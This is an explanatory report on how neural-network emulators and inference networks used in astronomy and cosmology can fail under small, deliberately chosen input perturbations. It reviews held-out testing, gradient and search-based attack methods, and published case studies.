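# Adversarial vulnerability of neural-network emulators of physical simulations

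## What emulators do and what counts as an adversarial failure

A neural-network emulator, also called a surrogate, is a learned function that reproduces the output of a physics simulation in a small fraction of the time. Researchers run the simulator, S, on hundreds or thousands of chosen inputs, fit a network, f, to the resulting input-output pairs, and then use f in place of S. Computer scientists have known for over a decade that image classification networks can badly misclassify a picture after a tiny, deliberately chosen change to it. An emulator is adversarially vulnerable if a small, deliberately chosen change to its input can likewise make f no longer agree with S.

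Emulators are attractive because they are fast. Wallis, Knigge and colleagues (2026), in *SPECULATE*, use a simulator named SIROCCO to interpret the spectra of gas winds that blow off the discs around white dwarfs and black holes. One run takes at least one to two core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour), and a run for the dense winds of active galaxies can take thousands. Their emulators for white-dwarf winds produce a spectrum in 1 to 40 milliseconds.

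That matters because fitting a model to data takes a great many runs of the model. A sampling program proposes a set of physical parameters, obtains the predicted observation, and adds up the squared differences between prediction and data, each divided by the squared measurement error. It accepts or rejects the proposal based on that total, then proposes again. After many thousands of rounds, the accepted values approximate the posterior, the range of parameters that the data allow. On one core, 100,000 rounds would take more than eleven years with the shortest SIROCCO runs, but between two minutes and a little over an hour with the emulator. However, the loop never runs S again, so an error in f passes into the posterior unless someone has allowed for it. Some emulators estimate their own uncertainty, which the fit can add to the measurement error, but a single plain neural network does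 not.

### Ten inputs or four hundred million

Emulators vary widely in how much input they take. Yang, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Ten-dimensional neural network emulator for the nonlinear matter power spectrum*, built GokuNEmu, a parameter-level emulator whose input is ten numbers, including the density of matter, the sum of the neutrino masses and two numbers for how dark energy changes over time. The output is the matter power spectrum, a curve that gives how strongly matter clumps at each length scale. They trained it on 36 simulations of 27 billion particles each and 1,128 pairs of simulations that needed much less computation. One network learns the spectrum from the pairs, and another learns the ratio that corrects it to match the 36 large simulations. A prediction takes about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

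A field-level emulator takes in a whole map or grid. Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2022) describe one in *Field Level Neural Network Emulator for Cosmological N-body Simulations*. It replaces a simulation that moves 512³ particles, about 134 million, under their mutual gravity through thousands of time steps. The emulator takes each particle's displacement under a simple linear theory of gravitational growth, together with the matter density, and predicts the displacement that the full simulation would give. A second network does the same for velocities. Each displacement has three components, so the emulator takes in about 400 million numbers and outputs as many.

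Cosmologists want such an emulator because a power spectrum leaves out much of the information in a map of the universe. To fit the map itself, they have to treat the initial conditions as unknowns alongside the cosmological parameters, and full simulations are far too slow for that. Jamieson and colleagues note another advantage of neural networks, which is that they are differentiable, so one can quickly compute how the output changes with every input. A sampler can use these derivatives to explore a space of hundreds of millions of dimensions, and an attacker can use them to look for inputs that make the emulator fail.

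GokuNEmu and the N-body emulator run forward, from parameters or initial conditions to something observable, while an inference network works back from observed data to the physical parameters behind them. Both kinds are neural networks and appear in the same cosmology papers, so readers can easily mistake a demonstration about one for a demonstration about the other. But a change to the input affects the correct output differently in the two cases. Altering a sky map by less than the telescope's noise doesn't change the matter density of the universe that produced it, so a large shift in the inferred density is a mistake. When a simulation's initial conditions are altered, the correct final state changes too.

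### Searching for the worst small change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change d to an input x, found by search, that makes a network's output as wrong as possible. Researchers usually write the limit on its size as ‖d‖ ≤ ε. Under the maximum norm, no single entry of the input may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the overall length of d may not exceed ε. Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, set this limit at 5% of the length of the turbulent flow field they perturb. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, instead limit the number of inputs changed. They alter at most one, three, five or ten of the 102 inputs to a heat-exchanger emulator, but each altered value may be anywhere within one standard deviation of its average in the training data, so the perturbation is sparse but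 not necessarily small.

The standard search uses the network's slopes. Let L(d) be the quantity to maximise, which for an emulator is the squared difference between f(x+d) and S(x+d). Adesoji and Chen (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*, give the update rule in one line:

d ← clip( d + α · sign(∇L(d)) )

Here ∇L(d) is the list of slopes of L, one for each input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, α is the step size, and clip keeps each entry of d between −ε and ε. One step from d = 0 with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method. Taking many smaller steps is projected gradient ascent, usually called projected gradient descent (PGD) in the literature. Adesoji and Chen took ten steps and restarted the search ten times.

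Over a short enough distance, L responds almost linearly, so the effects of small changes to many inputs add up. If n inputs all have slopes of about size g, pushing each one by ε in its harmful direction raises L by about n·g·ε. Random pushes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move L by about √n·g·ε. For GokuNEmu's ten inputs, a chosen perturbation therefore moves L about three times as far as a typical random one. For the N-body emulator's 400 million inputs, the factor is about 20,000. Real slopes are unequal, which lowers the advantage, and no network is exactly linear. Even so, passing any number of tests with random noise would not show whether a field-level emulator can withstand chosen noise.

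An attacker who can query an emulator but cannot see inside it cannot compute its slopes directly. With ten inputs, the attacker can still approximate them well using eleven calls to f, one at x and one with each input nudged. For larger problems, there are search methods that need no slopes. Roy and colleagues use differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations, mixes them to make new ones, and retains whichever of the old and new does more damage. They allow 150 generations, and an attack takes about two minutes on a graphics processor. A search of this kind probably could not handle hundreds of millions of free inputs, because there would be vastly more directions to try than calls available.

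### Why the simulator has to run again

If a search finds a perturbation d for which f(x+d) is very different from f(x), the emulator has not necessarily failed, because S(x+d) may be just as different from S(x). *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) separates three quantities that an attack might maximise. The table gives the value of each for a perfect emulator and for one that is exact at x but does not respond to the perturbation.

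| Quantity | Perfect emulator | Emulator that ignores d |
|---|---|---|
| ‖f(x+d) − f(x)‖ | as large as the simulator's own change | zero |
| ‖f(x+d) − S(x)‖ | as large as the simulator's own change | zero |
| ‖f(x+d) − S(x+d)‖ | zero | as large as the simulator's own change |

Only the measure in the bottom row scores both cases correctly. The upper two penalise the perfect emulator for following the physics and give a perfect score to the one that ignores it. In this report, emulator error therefore means the difference between f and S at the same input, and an adversarial failure is a small perturbation d that makes f(x+d) differ greatly from S(x+d).

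The definitions in the upper rows come from image classification, where they cause few problems. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) gives the same three definitions for classifiers, and notes that comparing with the old prediction is equivalent to comparing with the truth at the new point if the picture still looks the same to a person and the classifier was originally right. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) does not use the comparison with the truth at the new point because perturbed points usually have no labels. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) excludes by definition any perturbation that changes the true label. For emulators, that would exclude nearly every perturbation, since almost any change of input changes S a little. However, emulator researchers, unlike image researchers, have a program that computes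 the right output for any input they choose.

Studies do not always compare the emulator's output with the solver's output for the same perturbed input. Roy and colleagues count an attack on the heat exchanger as a success when f(x+d) differs from f(x) by more than 30%. The inputs open to attack include the fluid's speed and temperature at the inlet, which would also affect a real heat exchanger, and the score alone cannot separate that effect from the network's error. Four years earlier, Adesoji and Chen defined the error correctly but could compute it directly in only one of their three problems. In the other two, they compared f(x+d) with the solver's output for the nearest of 5,000 or 10,000 ready-made inputs, which they acknowledge could look quite unlike the perturbed one. Part of the gap they measured may therefore come from the difference between the two inputs.

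In turbulence, a small change to the input can greatly change the correct output. Dai and colleagues started two simulations of a turbulent flow 0.1% apart, under identical forcing. The gap grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1.15 turnover times (a turnover time is roughly how long the largest eddies take to go round). The correlation between the flows stayed above 0.9 for seven turnover times and was below one half after ten. If a flawless emulator jumped ten turnover times ahead in a single call, a 0.1% change of input would give a mostly different flow, and anyone who compared f(x+d) only with f(x) would wrongly report a very successful attack. Cosmic structure shows some of the same sensitivity. Jamieson and colleagues describe the orbits of particles inside haloes, the dense clumps in which galaxies form, as fairly chaotic.

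But chaos takes time to amplify a disturbance. Over one step, a twentieth of a turnover time, the fastest-growing disturbance that Dai and colleagues could find grew by only 3.6%. Random noise at the smallest scales shrank to 42% of its original size because viscosity damped it. So when the input to an emulator of that step changes, the correct output changes by about as much or less.

Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, study a smoother system, the viscous Burgers equation, a simplified one-dimensional model of a fluid. They argue from continuous dependence, which means that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the solution, and conclude that the solver's output barely changes while the network's changes greatly. This is reasonable for small perturbations, but theirs are bumps up to 0.3 high, by their own estimate 30 to 60% of the input's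 typical peak. A rough calculation from their viscosity and run time suggests that diffusion alone would reduce the height of such a bump by only about a quarter, so the correct solution must also change noticeably. Their figures are still reliable because they reran the solver at each attacked input, but a study that relied on the same argument without rerunning the solver would have weaker evidence.

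Continuous dependence can stand in for a rerun when it comes with a number. If S moves by at most K times the size of the perturbation, then

‖f(x+d) − S(x+d)‖ ≥ ‖f(x+d) − f(x)‖ − K‖d‖ − ‖f(x) − S(x)‖.

The emulator's error at x+d is at least the change in its output, minus the most that the simulator's output could have changed, minus the emulator's error at x. With K = 1, a perturbation of size 1, an existing error of 2 and a change of 20 in the emulator's output, f(x+d) is wrong by at least 17. Over ten turnover times of turbulence, K runs into the thousands, so the right-hand side will generally be negative and the inequality gives no information. Knowing only that K is finite therefore doesn't help. Even the 3.6% for a single step is the largest growth that a search found, which is good evidence about K but not proof.

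A rerun requires a perturbed input that the simulator can start from, so Dai and colleagues remove any part of a perturbation that would compress their incompressible fluid. The rerun must also repeat any randomness, so they replay the same recorded forcing. SIROCCO works by random sampling, and the spectra in one of the libraries that Wallis and colleagues computed have noise of about 2%. A 2% disagreement between f and S at a given wavelength in that library could therefore be just noise in S.

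An attacker does not have to run the simulator during the search. Sun points out that an attacker can use one quantity to guide the search and another to judge its result, and that only the judging requires S(x+d). Sun's preferred attack runs the solver at every step and differentiates through it, which steers the search towards inputs where f and S respond differently, but many simulation codes cannot supply those derivatives. Dai and colleagues take thirty ascent steps using only the network, then call the solver once per perturbed state to compute the correct next state. For an emulator like GokuNEmu, a single solver call at full resolution would mean running another simulation of 27 billion particles.

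## What held-out tests show and what they miss

Yang and colleagues had 36 of those large simulations, and GokuNEmu needed all of them for training, so they tested it by leave-one-out cross-validation. They took one large simulation out of the training set, fitted the emulator to the rest, and compared its prediction with the power spectrum of the missing simulation. They then repeated this with the next simulation. Each comparison is a held-out test, because it uses a run that the emulator was not trained on. Held-out tests are the main evidence astronomers give that their emulators are accurate.

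Twenty-one of the simulations cover wide ranges of the ten parameters, and fifteen cover a smaller region within those ranges. GokuNEmu's error, averaged over the held-out simulations, 34 moments in cosmic history and 137 length scales, is 0.45% in the wide region and 0.18% in the narrow one. An older emulator, built from the same simulations with a different statistical method, had an error of 2.92% in the wide region.

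Twenty-one tests are not many for ten parameters. Splitting each parameter's range in half divides the wide region into 1,024 compartments, and 21 simulations can fall in at most 21 of them, or about 2%. The tests are still informative, because the matter power spectrum changes gradually as the parameters change, and the emulator's error presumably does too. If so, a small error at one point is evidence of small errors in a sizeable region around it.

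A simulator that needs less computing time allows a far larger test set. In *SE3D*, Ramnichal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) emulate SKIRT, a code that follows packets of light through the dust of a model galaxy and takes about 4.5 minutes on 60 processors. Their emulator takes 16 numbers, such as the mass of the stars, the thickness of the dust disc and the viewing angle, and predicts how the galaxy's brightness, size and shape vary with wavelength. They ran SKIRT on 61,261 model galaxies, recorded each one from 15 random angles, and kept 8% of the galaxies for testing, which gave 75,000 unseen cases. They put all 15 views of a galaxy in the same subset, so no test case was merely a new view of a training galaxy. However, the 75,000 cases come from only about 4,900 distinct galaxies.

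The typical errors were 0.043 dex in brightness, 0.030 in size, 0.004 in apparent axis ratio and 0.056 in the Sérsic index, which describes how concentrated the light is. One dex is a factor of ten, so 0.043 dex is about 10% and 0.056 about 14%. These figures are median absolute errors, multiplied by 1.4826 so that they equal the standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve. The median is a poor way to detect rare failures, because it would be exactly the same if the worst 40% of the errors were a hundred times larger.

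Ramnichal and colleagues looked for weak spots by computing the rank correlation between each input and the size of the error. The only strong correlation was with the axis ratio: errors grow towards edge-on views but stay below 0.01 dex. They also mapped the median error across a diagram of galaxy colours and found it slightly higher only where few real galaxies lie. These checks would catch an error that rises or falls steadily along one input, but they could easily miss one that peaks in the middle of a range or appears only for a particular combination of dust mass, disc thickness and viewing angle.

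### A ridge of bad predictions

A localised failure of this kind can occur with just two inputs. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Emulators of Stellar Evolution for Precision Asteroseismology*, Gluck, Bellinger and colleagues (2026) emulated the evolution of stars with roughly the Sun's mass. The inputs are the star's mass and age. The outputs are its temperature, its luminosity and two properties of its oscillations, including the average spacing between their frequencies. For their main tests, they used fast fitting formulas as the simulator, which let them compute 2,000 tracks (each the life history of one star) and hold out 399.

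They also based an accuracy standard on telescope measurements. The Kepler space telescope measured the frequency spacing of its best targets to about 0.1%, so an emulator with a larger error would spoil the measurement. The table gives results for networks trained on data sets of three sizes, with errors in the frequency spacing shown as multiples of that 0.1%.

| Tracks for training and validation | Predictions within 0.1% | Median error | Worst error |
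|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62% | 0.7 | about 100 |
| 200 | 96% | 0.2 | about 14 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.1 | about 10 |

With 500 tracks, the worst error is still about 1%, which is ten times the smallest difference the telescope can measure and about seventy times the median error. The first two columns of results don't show this, and on their own they would suggest that the problem is solved.

The bad predictions lie along a ridge, at the masses where stars begin to develop convective cores. Energy leaves the core as radiation in lighter stars, while in heavier ones convection carries it out and mixes fresh hydrogen in. Two stars of nearly equal mass can therefore evolve quite differently, and a network fitted to too few tracks misplaces the boundary between the two types.

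Gluck and colleagues then examined how the error affects the inferred mass. They took a test star of 1.0189 solar masses, fixed its age at 8.91 billion years, and used ensembles of 15 networks that differed only in their random training seed to find which masses would fit its frequency spacing. The 500-track ensemble gave a single peak at the right mass, while the 25-track ensemble gave three peaks. Inferring a mass requires running the emulator backwards, so the mass error is the error in frequency spacing divided by the slope of spacing against mass. Small wiggles in the network's output hardly show on a plot of the track, but they can change that slope a lot. Gluck and colleagues point out that error statistics on the test set would not reveal these false peaks.

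They repeated the exercise for a hypothetical instrument ten times more precise than Kepler, and the 500-track ensemble also split into several peaks, all between 1.0187 and 1.0192 solar masses. Age was fixed throughout, so the experiment measures only the effect on mass. In a real fit, where age is also unknown, an error in one could appear partly as an error in the other. The problem also extends beyond the fitting formulas. Gluck and colleagues applied the same standard to three widely used libraries of stellar tracks and found none of them dense enough in this mass range.

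Still, the held-out tests worked here because the 399 test tracks lie on average a thousandth of a solar mass apart, close enough to trace the whole ridge. The same density along each of ten inputs would take about 10²⁶ tests.

### Testing a whole field

In the SE3D work, each added input roughly doubled the number of training cases needed for a given accuracy. At that rate, nobody could train a network with 400 million inputs. The field-level N-body emulator avoids this problem because it applies the same weights everywhere in the box and predicts each particle's motion from its surroundings alone, so one simulation supplies millions of overlapping examples. Those surroundings still stretch about 200 Mpc/h across (a megaparsec, Mpc, is 3.26 million light-years, and h is the Hubble parameter, about 0.7) and contain roughly a million particles, or three million input numbers.

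Jamieson and colleagues trained their emulator on 1,757 simulations, used 122 to check for overfitting, and held out 121 for testing. Each simulation has its own cosmological parameters and random initial conditions. The team compared emulator and simulator mostly through summaries such as the power spectrum. Two maps can have the same amount of structure at every scale but in different places, so the team also computed the correlation r between predicted and true density waves of each length, and reported 1 − r². Down to wavelengths of about 6 Mpc/h, the amplitudes were accurate to about 1%, and 1 − r² stayed below 2% even in the worst cases. However, the emulator produced 10 to 20% too many small haloes.

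Every training simulation started from a Gaussian random field, in which each wave gets an independent random amplitude and phase. Another test used six simulations with non-Gaussian initial conditions, and the errors were indistinguishable from those of a Gaussian one. This is encouraging, but the change was mild and wasn't chosen to make the emulator fail. The primordial gravitational potential is of order 10⁻⁵, and the non-Gaussian term, at the strength tested, alters it by roughly one part in a thousand.

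Scoggins, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Universe*, tested the trained emulator on boxes 3 Gpc/h on a side, three times as wide as any in its training. Such boxes contain waves much longer than the network's field of view, so it was not obvious that the emulator would remain accurate. They ran full simulations of 1,536³ particles for eight sets of cosmological parameters, and fed the emulator the same initial conditions in pieces of 128³ particles. The emulator's power spectrum matched the simulations' within about 2% when they used true particle positions, and its bispectrum, a three-point statistic, within about 5%. The emulator misplaced particles slightly in the dense interiors of haloes. It needed less than 10 processor-hours per box, compared with about 9,000 for the simulation.

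This tested extrapolation in volume but not in cosmology, because the eight parameter sets came from the same wide ranges as the training simulations, although some were far from anything that observations allow. The initial conditions were also random draws of the same kind as in training. The summary statistics average over many waves. In a box of the training size, one point of the power spectrum at a wavelength of 6 Mpc/h combines roughly 300,000 waves, so if the emulator lost one entirely, the point would move by about 0.0003%.

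Agreement with an outside reference is also weaker evidence of accuracy if the training data were tuned to match that reference. In *A field-level emulator for modified gravity*, Saadeh, Koyama and Morice-Atkinson (2024) trained a related network to convert a simulation under ordinary gravity into one under a modified law. Its power spectra matched those of its target simulations to 1%. They also report 1.5% agreement with eMantis, an emulator that another team built from more accurate simulations. But they had tuned their own simulations to match eMantis before training, so this agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked and that the network fitted the tuned simulations.

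### Inputs with known answers

Held-out simulations resemble the training simulations by design. In *Simple lessons from complex learning*, Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2022) tested a related version of the N-body emulator, trained for a single set of cosmological parameters, on inputs very unlike its training simulations. They used simple arrangements of matter that can be solved exactly or almost exactly, and also ran N-body simulations of the arrangements that were waves.

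The first inputs were 24 uniform spheres, some denser than their surroundings and some emptier. The network's final densities closely matched theory for moderate spheres and were slightly off for extreme ones, mostly because it blurred their sharp edges. The next inputs were single plane waves in which particles move back and forth along the direction of the wave. The predicted amplitude was within 1% of the simulation for the longest waves and within 3% for waves a sixteenth of the box length, but it was too high for many of the shorter ones. For two waves at an angle, which interact and generate further waves, the network reproduced the overall pattern. None of these inputs resembles a random field, so the results are good evidence that the network had learned something about gravity that applies to new arrangements.

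Then they tried transverse waves, in which particles move at right angles to the direction of the wave. The difference matters because of gravity. The amplitude A of a longitudinal wave obeys

A″ + (2 + H′/H) A′ = (3/2) Ωₘ A

where primes denote rates of change with the logarithm of the universe's size, H is the expansion rate and Ωₘ is the fraction of the universe's energy density in matter. The right-hand side is the pull of gravity. Particles pile up at some places, attract more particles, and the wave grows. A transverse wave only slides particles sideways, nothing piles up, and the right-hand side is zero. In the simulations its amplitude levelled off. The network instead made it grow exactly as a longitudinal wave would, and added compressions that should not exist. Jamieson and colleagues write that the model "fails completely" on these inputs.

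They had expected this, because cosmological simulations leave out transverse waves, which either decay or amount to a relabelling of the particles. A wave in three dimensions has one longitudinal direction and two transverse ones, so neither the training simulations nor the held-out ones vary along about 270 million of the N-body emulator's 400 million input dimensions. Even a perfect score on the held-out simulations would therefore be no evidence of how the emulator behaves in two thirds of its input space.

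This problem will affect someone who can change each input number freely, but not a cosmologist who computes the displacements from a density map, as is usual, because those displacements are purely longitudinal. Summaries of the tests can also omit the caveat. In their introduction, Saadeh and colleagues mention the spheres and plane waves and report that the network reproduced known solutions correctly, but they leave out the transverse waves, whose solution is also known.

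### Rare failures and bad directions

If an emulator passes on all N unseen test inputs, the result puts an upper limit on its failure rate in use, provided the test inputs are random draws from the same population as the inputs it will meet in use. If a share p of that population would fail, the chance that all N draws miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence.

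| Emulator | Numbers in the input | Unseen runs | Share of failures still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GokuNEmu, wide region | 10 | 21 | 13% |
| SE3D | 16 | about 4,900 galaxies | 0.06% |
| N-body emulator, training-size boxes | about 400 million | 121 | 2.4% |
| N-body emulator, 3 Gpc/h boxes | about 11 billion | 8 | 31% |

These figures assume that every run met the user's standard, and they count each run as one test. Counting this way is too pessimistic for the N-body emulator when a failure depends only on local surroundings, because one simulation box contains many separate regions.

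Held-out tests can establish how often an emulator fails on ordinary inputs just as well in a billion dimensions as in two. But for maps of cosmic structure, no amount of held-out data can cover all possible inputs. Even if each of 400 million variables could take only two values, the number of combinations would have about 120 million digits. Random draws would almost certainly miss a failure that affects one input in 10⁴⁰, but an attacker who searches for it could still find it.

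How bad could such an input be if the average error is small? Here is an invented example, meant only as an illustration. Let S be a rotation, which preserves length, so a 1% change of input changes the correct output by 1%. Let the emulator be perfect except along one input direction, u:

f(x) − S(x) = s (u·x) v

Here u and v are fixed unit vectors, u·x is the component of x along u, and the gain s sets the size of the error. For random unit-length inputs in n dimensions, (u·x)² averages 1/n, so the typical error is s/√n.

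A cubic grid with 128 cells on a side and one number in each cell has n of about 2.1 million and √n of about 1,448. If the typical error on held-out tests is 1%, s is about 14.5. A perturbation of length 0.01 along u, which is 1% of the input, then adds an error of about 14.5%, while a random perturbation of the same length typically adds 0.01%. With n = 6 and the same typical error, s is about 0.024, and the worst 1% perturbation adds about 0.02%.

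Held-out tests on the large grid would not reveal the emulator's adversarial vulnerability. The largest error in 121 tests would probably be a little under 3%. The chance that a random input has an error of 14.5% is around 10⁻⁴⁷.

The example is the worst case because it puts all of the error in one direction. If the error were spread evenly over all directions, every 1% perturbation would add 0.01%, and an attacker could do no better than a random perturbation. Real networks probably lie somewhere between. The N-body emulator is designed so that shifting the input shifts the output with it, which means a small pattern that causes a large error in one corner of the box will do so everywhere else. A 128³ grid has room for about 2,100 separate copies of a pattern ten cells wide. Spreading the error over that many directions reduces what an adversarial 1% perturbation adds to about 0.3%, which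 is still thirty times the effect of a random one. This reduction doesn't apply to a pattern that fills the whole box, such as a single plane wave.

Real inputs are also not random in the sense of the example, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. For an error that is linear in the input, the average squared error in a held-out test is

λ₁s₁² + λ₂s₂² + … + λₙsₙ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the test inputs along direction i (measured from zero) and sᵢ is the gain there. If λᵢ is small, sᵢ can be large without much effect on the total. In the cosmological training fields, short waves have far smaller amplitudes than long ones, so the tests give them little weight. For transverse waves λᵢ is zero, and the gain could be anything. This makes the hidden error potentially worse than in the example with random inputs.

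Networks are not linear either, so a steep slope may get steeper, or it may flatten out after a short distance, which would limit the error. The arithmetic therefore proves only that an emulator can have a low average error and still be very wrong on some inputs. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given emulator has such inputs.

### Why more inputs leave an emulator more exposed

In the linear example with n inputs, the worst-case error can be at most √n times the typical error, which is only 4 times even for SE3D's 16 inputs. Having few inputs also makes it possible to check for such a gap. If the error of a ten-parameter emulator were a quadratic function of its inputs, 66 well-placed simulations would determine it everywhere. For 16 inputs, the number is 153. GokuNEmu's 36 large simulations fall short of the 66 because each run takes so much computation, but a few dozen more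 would be enough. SE3D runs take minutes, and its builders already have thousands.

The smoothness assumption fails at the convective-core ridge, even with only two inputs. An emulator with a few input parameters can be badly wrong in a narrow region, and a small change in a star's mass can move the star into that region. But the user can add test runs where the physics changes quickly or where an ensemble of networks disagrees. Gluck and colleagues found that their networks disagreed most along the same ridge where the errors appeared.

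None of this applies to a field-level emulator. Even if its error were exactly linear, determining that error from test runs alone would require about 400 million simulations, one for each input dimension. The published tests used 121 simulations at the original box size and eight at the larger one.

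## Attacks on networks used in astronomy

Since about 2020, astronomers have attacked several of the networks they use. Nearly all of these networks infer physical properties from observations. They take in a map, a spectrum or an image and output cosmological parameters, the composition of a star or the type of a galaxy. The attacks therefore provide only indirect evidence about emulators.

### A pattern in a map of dark matter

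Horowitz and Melchior (2022), in *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics*, attacked a neural network that estimates the cosmological parameters Ωₘ (the matter density) and σ₈ (a measure of how clumpy the matter is) from a map. To train it, they ran 10,000 simulations with a particle-mesh code, which computes gravity on a grid and gives up some accuracy for speed. Each simulation followed 64³ particles in a box 128 Mpc/h wide. They call these simulations very coarse by cosmological standards. They varied Ωₘ from 0.05 to 0.55 and σ₈ from 0.5 to about 1, projected the matter onto two-dimensional maps, and kept 30% of the data for testing.

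The network is a mixture density network, which outputs a probability distribution built from bell curves. Horowitz and Melchior used a single bell curve, so the output amounts to a best value and an error bar for each parameter. They randomly rotated and shifted the maps during training to make the network more robust.

The attack used ten steps of the gradient method, each of which changed every pixel's value by 0.01 in the direction that increased the network's error, so no pixel could change by more than 0.1 in total. The map's power spectrum changed by less than 0.1%, far less than it naturally varies from one patch of the universe to another, but the inferred parameters shifted by about two standard deviations.

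No telescope is likely to produce such a pattern by accident, so Horowitz and Melchior also built a more realistic change, which they call an unknown systematic. It depends only on the density x in each pixel:

x → x + β / (1 + exp(ax + b))

A miscalibrated detector might have an effect like this, as might unforeseen behavior of gas in galaxy clusters. The parameters a and b were tuned by hand to 0.25 and −15, and β was set to 3 to make the mean squared change similar to that of the gradient attack. The printed formula probably has a sign error. As it stands, it adds nearly 3 to every pixel with a density well below 60, which would make the mean squared change about 900 times the largest that the gradient attack could cause. With the sign of the exponent reversed, it adds 3 only to pixels denser than about 60, and the mean squared changes of the two attacks match if about one pixel in a thousand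 is that dense. The reversed sign would also fit an effect inside clusters.

The hand-tuned change did almost as much damage as the gradient attack. Horowitz and Melchior measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The divergence between the posteriors for the altered and unaltered maps averaged 1.05 for the gradient attack and 0.98 for the hand-tuned change. For bell curves of equal width, the divergence is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so these averages correspond to typical shifts of about 1.4σ. A 2σ shift would give a divergence of 2, so the 2σ figure probably describes the more strongly affected maps.

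They also compared the two attacked posteriors with each other, using a symmetric version of the divergence, and found an average of 0.67. Two shifts of 1.4σ in unrelated directions would typically give about 2 or more, so the two kinds of change apparently shifted the parameters in similar directions.

Such an error could lead to a false discovery. Suppose a survey team applies the network to real maps in which a calibration error has slightly altered the densest pixels. The network gives a value of σ₈ that disagrees with other measurements. The team checks the power spectrum and sees nothing wrong. But they chose the network because it uses information that the power spectrum misses, so they may not find the disagreement suspicious. They could take a low σ₈ as evidence for heavier neutrinos or a different law of gravity, since both would change how fast matter clumps.

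One map would persuade hardly anyone, because chance alone produces a 2σ deviation about one time in twenty. But combining more maps reduces random errors without reducing a systematic one. If every map shifted by 1.4σ in the same direction, thirteen maps together would give a 5σ deviation, the usual threshold for a discovery in particle physics. Horowitz and Melchior report the average size of the effect, but not whether it has the same direction in every map. A fixed function of density could plausibly shift every map the same way.

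Horowitz and Melchior adjusted the systematic until the network failed, so their experiment shows that a harmful function of density exists, but not that ordinary calibration errors are harmful. They tested only one architecture, and point out that others might be more robust. They also compared the network with the power spectrum rather than with an exact calculation of what the altered map implies. A full map holds much more information than its power spectrum, so even perfect inference from the map might give a wrong answer if the map contains a pattern that the simulations never do. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the shift comes from a badly fitted network and how much from relying on small details of the map, though the survey team would get the wrong answer either way.

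### Fitting a spectrum or reading it off

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Linear and Deep-Learning Regressions in Astronomy*, Huang, Martin and colleagues attacked three methods for analysing starlight: a linear regression, a neural network called AstroNN and a model called The Cannon. The comparison gives some idea of what makes a network vulnerable. The team did the work as a student project at New York University and submitted it to a 2020 conference.

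All three methods estimate a star's labels, such as its temperature and chemical composition, from its spectrum. *Deep learning of multi-element abundances from high-resolution spectroscopic data* (2018) explains that AstroNN maps the spectrum directly to the labels. The Cannon predicts the spectrum from the labels, and the user then looks for the labels whose predicted spectrum best fits the observed one. Statisticians call methods like AstroNN discriminative and methods like The Cannon generative. The linear regression is also discriminative.

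Huang and colleagues attacked 1,000 spectra from APOGEE, a survey of stars in the Milky Way, using a single step of the fast gradient sign method on each. They divided the resulting error by the error from random perturbations of the same size, and called this ratio the sensitivity quotient. At a step size of 0.01, it was 6.93 for AstroNN, 6.92 for a linear regression and 4.50 for The Cannon.

Huang and colleagues suggest that generative models may resist attack because they follow the causal direction, from the star to its light. A simplified case with a single label shows why this could help. A linear regression predicts the label as w·x, a weighted sum of the pixels in the spectrum x, so a perturbation u moves the prediction by w·u. As with the transverse waves, training does not pin down the response in directions along which the training data never vary, and an attacker can exploit that.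 In a generative model, let g be the change in the predicted spectrum when the label rises by one unit. After a small perturbation, the best-fitting label moves by

(g·u) / (g·g)

If the perturbation u is orthogonal to the effect of the label, g·u is zero and the fit does not change. Among perturbations of a fixed length, the one parallel to g does the most harm, and it looks exactly like a real change in the star.

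In his blog post *my definition of an adversarial attack* (2019), David Hogg, an astronomer who helped supervise the project, defined an attack in a way that rules out such imitation. The perturbation must be small and at right angles to the direction in which the label should respond, but it must change the label much more than a step of the same length in that direction would. By this definition, nobody could successfully attack the idealised fit above. Hogg notes that the definition works only if one knows the expected response independently of the model. That is possible for stellar spectra, where physicists know which lines each element produces, but not for every problem.

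The sensitivity quotient does not separate relevant from irrelevant perturbations, so even a perfect model can have a high one. If a label affected 20 pixels equally and no others, a perfect linear fit would have a quotient of √20, or about 4.5, the same as The Cannon's. The quotient also leaves out the absolute size of the error, so a model that responds strongly to all noise, random or adversarial, could have a low quotient and still be unreliable.

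The ranking supports the causal explanation only weakly, because it included just one generative model. Huang and colleagues also see some support for the view that more flexible models are easier to attack, but the linear regression and the deep network scored almost the same. They acknowledge that their attacks were much less successful than those on image classifiers, and that stronger attacks might give a different result. An APOGEE spectrum has several thousand pixels, so a linear model's quotient could in principle exceed 80.

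### Single pixels and measurement errors

In autumn 2019, Hogg predicted in *What's an adversarial attack against a regression?* that changing a single pixel would disrupt the standard regressions used in astronomy. Huang and colleagues did not test this, leaving it for later. In *DeepAdversaries* (2021), Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues ran a similar test, but on a classifier that sorts galaxy images into spirals, ellipticals and mergers.

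The images came from a large simulation of galaxy formation, with added blurring and noise to match what is expected from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. The attack used differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients, to find one pixel and a new value for it that would change an image's classification. It succeeded on at least 136 of 150 images. Cosmic rays, dead detector pixels and image compression can all alter single pixels.

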